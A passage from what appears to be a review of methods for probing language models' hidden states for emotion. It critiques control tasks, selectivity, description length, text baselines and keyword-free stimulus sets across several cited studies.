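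The same design works for emotion. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts are angry, and the word "furious" appears in 320 of the angry texts and 80 of the others. A detector that labels a text angry whenever it contains "furious" gets 740 texts right, or 74%: the 320 angry texts with the word and the 420 other texts without it. Shuffling the labels among the texts with "furious", and separately among those without it, leaves these counts unchanged, so the detector still scores 74% and its selectivity is zero. A probe that scores 90% on the real labels can't be expected to exceed 74% on the shuffled ones, so it gains at least 16 points from something other than that word.

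Labels that change from token to token need another kind of shuffle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole label sequences between texts, which preserves any link between label and position. In its experiments, control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone would give. If most stories in a corpus end happily, this shuffle would keep the happy endings and so reveal a probe that only detects the end of a story.

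### A selective detector of one word

Shuffling within keywords exposes the "furious" detector only because the researcher thought of "furious" beforehand. A standard selectivity score can miss it altogether.

Selectivity doesn't measure whether a label coincides with something else in the text. Suppose every angry text in a dataset contains "furious" and no other text does. A probe that responds to this word scores 100%. The researcher then creates a control task by giving each topic a random label, angry or not angry. If the probe is too simple to memorise many of these arbitrary pairs, it might score only 60%. Its selectivity is the difference, 40 points, even though it detects only one word. The score correctly indicates that the probe didn't rely on memorising many pairs, because it only had to learn the rule that "furious" means angry.

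In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. The example shows that this doesn't follow. They also describe control tasks as random labels on inputs, but don't mention the repeated words that Hewitt and Liang's design depends on. Elsewhere they warn that a probe may respond to features that merely correlate with the property, and this warning also applies to selective probes.

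A low selectivity score can also mislead. A large probe that does read anger from the hidden states may score low because it can also memorise the control task's labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising probes for this, because the ideal solver of a control task only memorises, and much of knowing a language is memorisation too. Their objection has some force for emotion, because nobody could work out from general principles that "furious" means angry.

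### When the language model helps with the control task

Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can learn a control task, since random tags have nothing to do with language. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave each distinct word a random tag and compared GPT-2 with a copy whose weights were reset to random values. They trained two ordinary probes and a prefix, which is a series of artificial tokens placed before the text to make the model itself output the tag.

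| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Two-layer network | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on both the probe and the language model. Resetting the language model made all three methods much worse. One likely reason is that training makes it easier to tell words apart by their hidden states.

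The choice of test can reverse a comparison between methods. The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three, with 19.8 points against 24.4 for the network and 40.8 for logistic regression. But another common test measures how much a method learns by itself, by having it predict the real tags from the reset model, which has learned nothing about language. The prefix learns the least on this test. It got 13.1%, hardly more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the network got 47.9%.

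Comparisons between layers have the same problem. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The second layer is therefore more selective only because individual words are harder to identify there. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on that layer have to rely less on word identity. This is plausible, but an emotion probe's selectivity could also rise from layer to layer while it detected emotion no better or slightly worse.

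### How much data the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easiest to apply, the procedure is:

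1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so that a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent and repeat until none remain.

The description length is the total number of bits. Suppose there are 1,000 texts with two possible labels, and a probe trained on the first 100 gives the correct label of every remaining text a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If another probe is no better than guessing until it has 800 labels, and then reaches 0.9, its total is about 830 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the one with the shorter description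 length found a pattern that takes much less data to learn.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, so selectivity was negative. Description length still separated the tasks clearly and was more stable across probe designs. Of the ten designs tested, eight had higher accuracy for the random tags on the word vectors, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real tags. A second version of the method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

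Emotion researchers could easily adopt this measure, since it only requires training the same probe on growing portions of the data. *From Encoding to Generation* already reports part of such a curve. Its probe reached 58.7% accuracy with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320, so it got most of its accuracy from relatively little data. But a short description doesn't mean that the probe detects emotion. A probe can learn from a handful of texts that the word "furious" goes with the label "angry", and after that the labels take almost no bits to encode.

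### Why hidden states can't hold more than the text

Random labels can't show whether a probe relies on wording, so the comparison has to be with the text itself. That comparison can't show that the hidden states contain emotional information the text lacks, because the model computes those states from the text.

Let Y be the emotion label, X the full text the model has received, and h the hidden states. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | X) for the uncertainty that remains once we know the text. The information that the text holds about the label is the difference:

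> I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The model computes h from X. Anyone who has the text could therefore compute h as well, so adding h to X removes no further uncertainty. Taking X away again can only increase the uncertainty or leave it unchanged:

> H(Y | X) = H(Y | X, h) ≤ H(Y | h)
>
> and therefore I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Pimentel and colleagues brought into the debate about probes. They showed that the hidden states of a whole sentence in the language model BERT contain as much information about a label as the sentence itself, if no two sentences produce identical hidden states. A single token's hidden state can contain less, but never more. The limit applies even when the label describes the model's own state, as long as X includes everything in the context and nobody steers the model.

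*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares a probe with a word-count classifier. The classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. The paper infers that Llama's hidden states contain information "beyond what is present in the text", but the gap shows only that the probe extracts something the word-count classifier couldn't.

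Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since it gives the best estimate of the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply with the example of an encrypted document. It holds the same information about its topic as the original, yet only the original is any use to a reader without the key. A language model similarly does work that makes a property easier to read. They therefore measure usable information, which depends on a chosen family V of probes, such as all logistic regressions:

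> usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in the family can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average without access to h. Processing can increase usable information, so it is useful to measure how much a simple probe gains from the hidden states compared with simple features of the text.

### Gain over a text baseline

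Pimentel and colleagues proposed an early version of this comparison. They keep the real labels and degrade the hidden state with what they call a control function, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word that ignores the context. The gain is the information that this step removes:

> gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

Probes predicted parts of speech better from BERT's hidden states than from fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tags. In the other six languages, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the probes must have fitted the hidden states less well than the word vectors. A small positive gain may also be due to imperfect fitting.

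In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. Their derivation assumes that the control function destroys all information about the label. That is true if the function substitutes random vectors, but not if it substitutes ordinary word vectors, which contain plenty of information about emotion. The experimental support is also weak, since the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this good agreement because accuracy and loss, two ways of scoring the same criterion, correlate no better. But correlations this low mean the choice of criterion will often change which probe looks best.

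Many researchers simply train one classifier on the text baseline, another on the hidden states, and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues show why this can understate what the hidden states contribute. A deep layer may have lost some information about individual words while adding information from context, and the loss hides the addition. Their solution, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both classifiers:

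> gain = score(baseline + hidden state) − score(baseline)

Suppose word counts and a hidden-state probe each classify 1,000 texts as angry or not:

| | Hidden-state probe right | Hidden-state probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts right | 700 | 100 |
| Word counts wrong | 120 | 80 |

A classifier using word counts alone scores 80% and the hidden-state probe alone scores 82%, but the probe correctly classifies 120 texts that the word-count classifier gets wrong. If a classifier given both inputs scores 88%, it gains eight points over word counts alone. The gain would be only about two points, to around 82%, if the probe were just using the same word information slightly more accurately.

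Hewitt and colleagues measured how much usable information ELMo's contextual layers add to its word vectors for several properties, including the sentiment of film reviews. A balanced positive-or-negative label has one bit of uncertainty. The first layer added 0.17 bits about sentiment and the second added 0.13. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score gave almost the same figures for sentiment. For parts of speech, subtraction made the second layer look clearly worse than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20), but the two were nearly equal (0.20 against 0.22) when the probe was given the word vectors along with each layer. Most of the information the second layer had lost was already in the word vectors.

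The size of a gain also depends on how much room there was for improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs the baseline, which it calls a floor, with a ceiling, the best prediction possible from the full input. If the baseline scores 80%, the probe scores 88%, and annotators disagree so much that no classifier can exceed 90%, the hidden states supply eight of the ten available points.

### Choosing the baseline

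A probe's gain over a baseline means little if the baseline is weak. *From Encoding to Generation* has two baselines, a classifier on word counts and a probe on the model's own word vectors. They scored within 0.1 points of each other, which suggests that a simple classifier can reach roughly 55% from these texts' vocabulary alone. The best probe scored nine points higher. The paper doesn't test a classifier that combines word counts with the probe's input, but if the classifiers were well fitted, the combined one would beat word counts alone by at least nine points, since it could give the word counts no weight.

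A baseline needs as much training data as the probe, and perhaps more. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text scored an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. A comparison using only the 500-label baseline would have overstated how much the probe added. For sentiment, a probe transferred from one model to another scored 0.97, while word counts scored 0.83. The paper attributes the difference to sarcasm and to negation such as "not bad", which word counts can't handle. The probe does improve on word counts, but a probe that classifies "not bad" correctly may still not represent any emotion beyond positive or negative tone.

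Stronger baselines can test whether a probe detects more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes for the capabilities that a user's request calls for and tests the probes on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes identified the target property in 79% of these requests, compared with about 62% for classifiers given short word sequences or sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate text-encoding model). An emotion probe that beat sentence embeddings by a similar margin on misleading texts would be much more convincing than one that beat only word counts.

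A baseline can also score below chance. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, the classifier trained on surface features of the text averaged 37% in cross-validation, although guessing would give about 50%. Such a low score may mean that the patterns it learned in one part of the data were reversed in another. The probe's 97% is still high, but beating this baseline doesn't rule out that the probe relies on surface cues.

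*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes closest to a full conditional test. Its probe predicts which groups of physics problems expose a language model's reliance on shortcuts, and it beat weighted word counts by 0.11 AUROC. A combination of several predictors without hidden states scored 0.705, and adding the hidden states raised this to 0.772. With only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.137, so the hidden states may have added nothing. One of the simpler predictors, based on the language model's uncertainty about its answer, scored 0.727 by itself, only 0.045 below the score with hidden states.

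The right baseline for an emotion probe depends on the claim. Word counts or averaged word vectors are a fair baseline for the claim that a probe detects more than vocabulary, and texts without emotion words make the test stricter. If the claim is that the probe reads a state of the particular model being probed, the baseline should be a strong classifier that receives the whole conversation. Such a classifier is usually a language model itself and may recognise the emotion as well as the probed model does. The probe would then have almost no advantage over the baseline, even if both models represented the emotion in detail.

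## Does the probe detect emotion words or topics?

A text baseline measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels. Researchers can also remove cues from the input by rewriting texts without emotion words, changing a single word or digit, or using pictures instead. If a probe still detects the emotion, it can't depend entirely on the removed cue.

### Emotion without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tests whether emotion probes depend on emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes under rules that ban emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and, across from a woman's seat, a man's photo and a small urn. The text never names grief, but most readers would recognise it. There are 12 vignettes for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing,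 amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion covers three topics, with four vignettes per topic. The grief vignettes are about bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship.

Keeman added 96 neutral texts on the same topics and 80 keyword-rich personal accounts from crowd-enVENT. Keeman ran the texts through six models: the base and assistant versions of Llama 1B, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B. Each prompt gave two worked examples and asked the model to name the emotion. The probes read the hidden state at the colon after "Answer", just before the model would answer.

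A probe that separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model, and 1.000 in nearly all. It reached this level 9% to 38% of the way through the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder when the texts had no emotion words. The table also shows how well probes trained on one kind of text worked on the other.

| Model | Eight-way AUROC, keyword-rich | Eight-way AUROC, keyword-free | Trained on rich, tested on free | Trained on free, tested on rich |
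|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, assistant | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, assistant | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Without emotion words, the eight-way score falls by about 7% in the smallest assistant model and about 1% in the largest models. Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms. One detects that something emotional is happening without needing keywords, and the other identifies which emotion it is and partly relies on keywords.

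The eight-way scores are good but further from perfect than they look. A score of 0.933 means that, on average, a vignette about rage ranks above 93.3% of the 84 vignettes about other emotions on the rage score, and five or six of them rank above it. Chance on this measure is 0.5. Keeman gives it as 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy.

We also can't attribute the whole drop to the missing keywords, because the two sets differ in author, topics and narrative person. The crowd-enVENT texts are first-person accounts, while the vignettes are in the third person. Adding one emotion word to each vignette and retesting it would isolate the word's effect.

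### Other differences between the texts

The near-perfect binary score comes from held-out texts, so memorising the training set can't explain it. The emotional and neutral texts must differ in some consistent way. But Keeman wrote both sets and describes the neutral texts as comparatively flat and procedural, so the difference might be style.

Keeman tested whether vividness alone triggers the probe, using 24 vivid descriptions of things like tidal flats, watchmaking and a morning market. The descriptions matched the emotional vignettes in sensory detail and sentence structure. Applied to Llama 1B, the probe classified none of them as emotional. Its average probability of emotion was 0.04, and the highest was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

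However, these descriptions involve no conflict between people, and no one in them has anything at stake. The original neutral texts share the vignettes' topics but are not vivid. A probe that responds only when a text is both vivid and about people's affairs would pass both tests without detecting emotion. A vivid but unemotional account of a family dinner would be a harder test.

The layer-by-layer scores suggest that wording matters in the early layers. At layer 0, the vivid descriptions had an average probability of 0.32, and some exceeded 0.5. Keeman calls the layer-0 probe effectively a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. By layer 10, the average was down to 0.04, so later layers seem to correct some misleading word cues. Keeman identifies layer 0 with the token embeddings, but the final colon has the same embedding in every text. Since the scores differ between texts,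 the layer-0 activations probably come from after at least one attention step.

The way Keeman split the texts for testing could also let the probe succeed by recognising topics. The eight-way probes used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Keeman balanced the emotions across the parts but doesn't mention keeping related vignettes together. With 12 vignettes per emotion, each part contains two or three of them. Every vignette shares its emotion and topic with three others, and at most two of those can be in the same part. The probe has therefore always trained on at least one vignette with the same emotion and topic as the one it is tested on. If the bereavement vignettes share words such as "urn" and "photo", the probe can recognise the scenario without representing grief.

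Training on two of an emotion's topics and testing on the third would prevent this, but it would leave little data, and the existing estimates are already rough. The 95% interval for the base version of Llama 8B extends to 1.003, although an AUROC can't exceed 1.

The prompt asks for an emotion, so the hidden state where the probe is applied also has to contain whatever the model needs to answer. The probe may therefore be detecting the answer the model is about to give, as Choi and Weber found in late layers. Keeman removed the prompt's two worked examples in one model and got almost the same scores, so the probe doesn't depend on those examples, but this doesn't rule out that it detects the answer.

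### Moving a probe to another kind of text

The transfer results are better evidence against keyword detection than the perfect binary score. A probe that responded only to emotion words would score about 0.5 on the vignettes, which contain none. Probes trained on the keyword-rich texts scored between 0.81 and 0.94. Because crowdworkers wrote those texts, Keeman's style can't explain this result. The probes might still be responding to other words that both sets share, such as words about funerals in texts about grief.

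Transfer from the vignettes to the keyword-rich texts worked better in every model. Keeman takes this to mean that probes trained without keywords learn a purer emotional signal. But the keyword-rich texts are also easier to classify, so almost any probe should do better on them. A fairer comparison subtracts each transfer score from the score of a probe trained and tested on the target set. For the assistant version of Llama 1B:

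> loss from rich to free = 0.933 − 0.809 = 0.124
>
> loss from free to rich = 0.999 − 0.924 = 0.075

The same calculation leaves a difference of five or six points in the two smallest models, but only 0.4 to 2.2 points in the four larger ones. Probes trained on keywords seem to rely on those keywords in small models, while in larger models most of the asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the test set.

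Keeman also measured whether the hidden states group by emotion or by kind of text, using the silhouette score:

> s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a text's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. In four of the six models, grouping by kind of text scored between 0.108 and 0.133, while grouping by emotion scored only between 0.038 and 0.044. In the assistant version of Llama 8B and the base version of Gemma 9B, grouping by emotion scored slightly higher than grouping by kind of text.

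The comparison somewhat favours the kind of text over emotion, because there are only two kinds of text but eight emotions. With eight groups, the nearest other group is usually closer, which lowers the score. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when pooling corpora with different mixes of emotions, such as mostly angry forum comments and mostly sad stories.

It is unclear whether the models group the vignettes by emotion or by topic. Keeman ran 48 tests, one for each combination of model and emotion, to see whether vignettes about the same emotion but different topics were unusually similar. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Keeman estimated that the tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as most of those observed, so the results are weak evidence either way.

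### Matched pairs

To allow more powerful tests, Keeman expanded the vignettes into *AIPsy-Affect*, a collection of 480 texts. It includes 192 keyword-free vignettes across eight emotions and six topics, each paired with a neutral text that has the same characters and setting and is about the same length. It also includes 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid but unemotional texts.

In one pair, a father looks through papers about his daughter's college fund. The two versions have 82 and 81 words, but the situation differs:

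| Rage | Neutral |
|---|---|
| He has thrown the papers on the floor | He has sorted the papers on the table |
| The account is empty | The balance has grown by 4% |
| His brother made six withdrawals, each just under the reporting threshold | The account received six automatic deposits |
| He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again | He picks up the phone to check the account online |

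The two texts in each pair share a topic and characters, and neither contains emotion words, so a probe that detected only emotion words, topics or characters couldn't tell them apart. With six topics, researchers could also train a probe on five and test it on the sixth, keeping both texts of each pair in the same set.

The story prompt used by Sofroniew and colleagues bans the emotion word and its direct synonyms. *AIPsy-Affect* is therefore wrong to include their stories when it claims that all the main earlier materials mark the target emotion in their wording. Keeman's rules also exclude descriptions of inner states, however, which the story prompt encourages.

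### Keyword-free texts still contain cues

Neither text in the rage pair uses emotion words, but their wording still differs considerably. "Thrown" in one becomes "sorted" in the other, and withdrawals become deposits. A classifier that counts words could learn these differences if they recur in other texts about financial betrayal.

Keeman's own checks show that this is a real concern. VADER is a tool that scores a text's sentiment mainly from a list of positive and negative words. It gave the emotional vignettes significantly lower scores than their neutral counterparts. We can work out the size of the difference from the reported test statistic, U = 11,500.5, which counts the pairings of any vignette with any neutral text in which the vignette scores higher:

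> AUROC = 1 − U / (192 × 192) = 1 − 11,500.5 / 36,864 ≈ 0.69

The neutral text has the more positive score in 69% of pairings. Keeman also tested DistilRoBERTa, a small language model trained to classify emotions in context. It scored the vignette as more emotional in 73% of pairings, only slightly better than VADER.

Keeman checked the words behind the VADER result and found that none names an emotion. They include "death", "died", "wrong" and "block", which describe situations. This supports the claim that the vignettes contain no emotion words, but a probe can learn from "died" as easily as from "grief". "Keyword-free" means only that the vignettes lack emotion keywords, and their other words can still indicate the emotion.

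VADER's scores don't identify the type of emotion. Its median score is −0.45 for amazement, which Keeman counts as positive, and slightly above zero for rage and grief. DistilRoBERTa identified the right emotion in 82.5% of keyword-rich texts but only 5.2% of the vignettes, because it labelled vignettes about most emotions as disgust.

But neither tool was trained on the vignettes, and a probe is. Linear probes scored 0.93 or more on the earlier vignettes, so a ready-made classifier can fail even when the emotion is recoverable. Similarly, a ready-made word list's failure doesn't show that word counts are uninformative. The missing baseline is a word-count classifier trained and tested on the same texts as the probe. If it scored 0.95 on the matched pairs, a probe's perfect score would be much less impressive.

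Keeman wrote all the texts alone, and no panel of readers confirmed that each vignette conveys its intended emotion, so the labels need checking too. Keeman also warns that the positive vignettes may be more engaging than their neutral counterparts, so a probe for admiration could be detecting interest instead.

### Changing a digit or a word

Tests can keep the wording much closer to constant. Sofroniew and colleagues started with 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog died that morning. The vector for the suggested emotion generally scored high, but the messages contain strong cues. The anger message ends with "I want to scream", and the guilt message includes "I feel terrible".

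The prompts in a second set differed only in a number. In one, a cheerful user says Tylenol has taken away all their pain and asks for help getting more. The user has taken either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" scores higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap is largest just before the assistant's reply.

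Surface sentiment can't explain this difference, because both messages are equally cheerful. The vector also couldn't have learned the difference as a quirk of its training data, because that data consisted of stories about terrified characters, where nothing would link the digit 8 to terror. The model has to combine the number with knowledge about the drug. The vector could still be detecting danger rather than fear, because the user feels great and nobody in the message is frightened. The reading before the reply may also reflect the worried answer the model is about to give.

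Tests with negation give a similar result. In early layers, the vector for an emotion has about the same score at the emotion word whether the text says "feeling" or "not feeling" that emotion. In later layers, the score for the negated version falls to nearly zero. An early-layer probe can therefore behave like a word detector even if a late-layer probe for the same emotion in the same model doesn't.

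The researchers also compared messages in which a user says that things in their marriage have been either really hard or really good, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the scores differ mainly at "hard" or "good". In late layers, some of the difference persists through the description of the party, and before the reply, the vector for "happy" scores much higher in the good version.

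This shows that the probe doesn't respond only to the current word. But it is weaker evidence than the Tylenol example, because attention could carry the sentiment of "hard" or "good" forward.

All three results come from a few examples that the researchers wrote. The results show that the vectors can respond to meaning, but not how often they do so in ordinary text.

### Good news and bad news

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) used a larger collection of prompts to separate valence from topic. The 100 sets of prompts covered academia, careers and personal life. In one set, the first prompt has the writer "just got accepted" into a dream PhD programme, the second replaces "accepted" with "rejected", and a neutral version mentions only an email about the programme.

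Venkatesh didn't use a probe for this test. The score comes from the probabilities of the model's next word:

> score = mean log-probability of positive words − mean log-probability of contrasting words

The positive words include "congratulations" and "glad", and the contrasting ones include "sorry" and "noted". A set counts as a flip if the score is higher for good news than for the neutral version, and lower for bad news than for the neutral version. The flip rate was 69% in Llama 1B, 80% in Qwen 1.5B and 85% in Qwen 3B.

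Venkatesh wrongly compares these rates with a chance level of 50%. If the two changes had random, independent signs, a flip would occur 25% of the time, so the results are further from chance than Venkatesh suggests. A model that responded only to the topic would never flip, because it would react to both kinds of news in the same way.

But the flip rates add nothing to the separate results for good and bad news. In Llama 1B, good news moved the score in the right direction in 79% of cases and bad news did in 88%. If the two were independent, we would expect both to happen in about 70% of the sets (0.79 × 0.88). The same calculation gives 79% and 85% for the Qwen models, almost exactly the observed rates.

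The test rules out an explanation based only on topic, but not one based on surface sentiment, because "accepted" and "rejected" have positive and negative associations of their own. Venkatesh found that the effect of bad news was concentrated in early layers, and acknowledged that words such as "rejected" and "failed" may be easy to detect without much context.

A better test would vary the word and the outcome independently:

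| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| "accepted" | The university accepted my application | The university accepted the complaint against me |
| "rejected" | The university rejected the complaint against me | The university rejected my application |

A detector of word sentiment would mistake the good complaint for the bad one, and vice versa. Venkatesh's prompts include one partial example, in which biopsy results are either "completely benign" or "positive" and require further treatment. Reporting results for such cases separately would be more informative than the overall flip rate.

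Emotion vectors seem to contain a lot of plain sentiment. Khan and colleagues scored tweets on their eight emotion vectors and trained a logistic regression to predict from those scores whether each tweet was positive or negative. It was right 88.7% of the time for the smaller of two Qwen models and 90.7% for the larger. So when the joy vector responds to a cheerful tweet, it may be detecting joy or just a positive tone.

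### Before any layer runs

Hollowell measured how much of the arrangement of emotion vectors comes from vocabulary alone by skipping the model's layers. For every word in the 205,200 stories, Hollowell looked up the fixed vector that Gemma 2 27B assigns to it before the first layer. The rest of the method stayed the same.

| | Word vectors only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
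| Correlation of second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The stories don't contain the names of their own emotions, so the valence correlation in the first column comes from the remaining vocabulary, such as words for crying or laughing. Those words alone are enough to arrange the emotions roughly from unpleasant to pleasant and to place near-synonyms close together. A map that groups "afraid" with "scared" is therefore poor evidence that the model infers what the characters feel.

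Word vectors might still make a worse probe for single texts. Each emotion's average covers 1,200 stories, which makes even small differences in word frequency detectable. In a single story, random variation could easily hide them.

Arousal seems to depend more on the model's layers, and Hollowell concludes that the network has to construct it. The measurement covers only the second component, so it supports a narrower claim. Hollowell cites earlier research showing that human ratings can be recovered from fixed word vectors, even though arousal isn't among the main components. The word vectors may therefore contain information about arousal in directions that this analysis doesn't examine. The correlation before any layer runs is also higher, at 0.28, when neutral variation isn't removed.

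### Where the scores peak

An emotion vector that mainly detected keywords should score highest on emotion words. Hollowell ran the 171 vectors over 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) and recorded the token on which each vector scored highest. For 90 of the vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the".

As a control, Hollowell ran the same analysis on random directions, which peaked on uninformative tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Extreme scores on these tokens are therefore partly a general feature of hidden states, and emotion vectors peak on content words more often than random directions do.

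Hollowell also examined the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion, or 3,420 in all. Only 148 of them contained the emotion's own name, so high scores mostly don't depend on that word. They may still depend on synonyms, since a document that scores high for "afraid" may contain "scared" instead.

Of the 148 documents that contain the emotion word, nine (6.1%) had their peak on it. The stored high-scoring documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would land on a word that occurs once less than 0.1% of the time. Hollowell takes the 6.1% as a sign that the vectors do not respond to the emotion word, but they respond to it far more than to a typical token, although they usually respond even more strongly to something else in the document.

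Some of those stronger responses are to stock signs of emotion. Of the 320 highest-scoring positions for 16 vectors related to fear, only 72 were distinct, and Hollowell describes the group as "a single racing-heart detector". This fits a warning by Sofroniew and colleagues that probes trained on such stories may favour stereotypical expressions of emotion.

Other peaks are harder to explain. A patent for a combustion engine was among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". For 36 vectors, the peak fell on the digit in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1", often in a sentence about how that person felt. The score at a single token therefore doesn't reliably show where the emotion is in a text, even when the surrounding passage is emotional.

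### From text to pictures

A photograph of an angry face contains no emotion words. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions in three models that process text and images. They used three sets of stories and four sets of images, including photographs of faces and computer-generated scenes.

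Within each model, the text vector and the image vector for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. They might still represent the same relationships between emotions in different directions. To test this, the researchers looked for a rotation R that turns the text vectors t(e) into the image vectors m(e) for five emotions:

> choose R to minimise Σ ‖R t(e) − m(e)‖², summed over five emotions

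They then applied the same rotation to the sixth emotion and compared the result with its image vector. For one set of face photographs and two sets of synthetic images, the average similarity was between 0.29 and 0.53. In all 27 comparisons, the similarity was clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled the emotions. Even a similarity of 0.53, however, accounts for only 28% of the image vector's squared length. With a second set of face photographs, RAF-DB, the similarity was at most 0.21, and fewer than half the comparisons clearly exceeded the shuffled results.

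Text vectors also affected how the models classified faces. When Xing and colleagues added the text vector for one emotion to the hidden states of an image, the model became more likely to choose that emotion and, on average, less likely to choose the other five. A vector that only detected keywords, with no connection to image content, shouldn't have this effect. However, the model still had to answer with an emotion word, so the test excluded such words only from the image. The average over the other five emotions could also hide an increase for a similar one, such as disgust when the researchers add the anger vector.

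The choice of stimuli affected how the six emotions were arranged more than the choice of model did. When two models processed the same stimuli, their arrangements agreed at a median of 0.95, but the arrangements from two sets of stimuli in the same model agreed at only 0.66. With RAF-DB, for instance, disgust was closer to happiness than with the other sets. A probe can therefore learn different things from a label such as "disgust" depending on which pictures or stories illustrate it.

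Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, reports an apparently stronger transfer result. Radwan averaged the hidden states of about 50 short texts for each of nine categories, eight emotions and neutral, and used the main direction along which the averages differ as a valence axis. Averages of image representations from a separate model gave a second axis. A two-parameter sentiment classifier trained on text then reached an AUROC of 0.961 on images.

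The classifier itself contributes almost nothing to this score. It has the form

> p(positive) = σ(a × position on the axis + b)

AUROC depends only on how the images rank, and changing a or b doesn't change the ranking as long as a stays positive. The score of 0.961 is therefore the AUROC of the image axis, which Radwan built from images sorted by emotion. Training on text can only determine which end of the axis counts as positive. The result does show that the same method finds a valence axis in both text models and image models.

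Radwan also built the text axis from only the names of the nine emotion categories. In Llama 3 8B, this axis predicted the sentiment of film reviews at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the axis built from the full short texts reached 0.77. But those texts also contain many other positive and negative words, so the higher score doesn't show that the axis captures the situations they describe.

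Testing a text-trained probe on images removes the wording, but the probe could still rely on whether the content is pleasant or unpleasant. Radwan's examples include a contented dog for tenderness and rotting fruit for disgust, which that difference alone would easily separate. Distinguishing fear from anger and sadness in pictures would be a harder test, because all three are unpleasant.

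## Whose emotion does the probe track?

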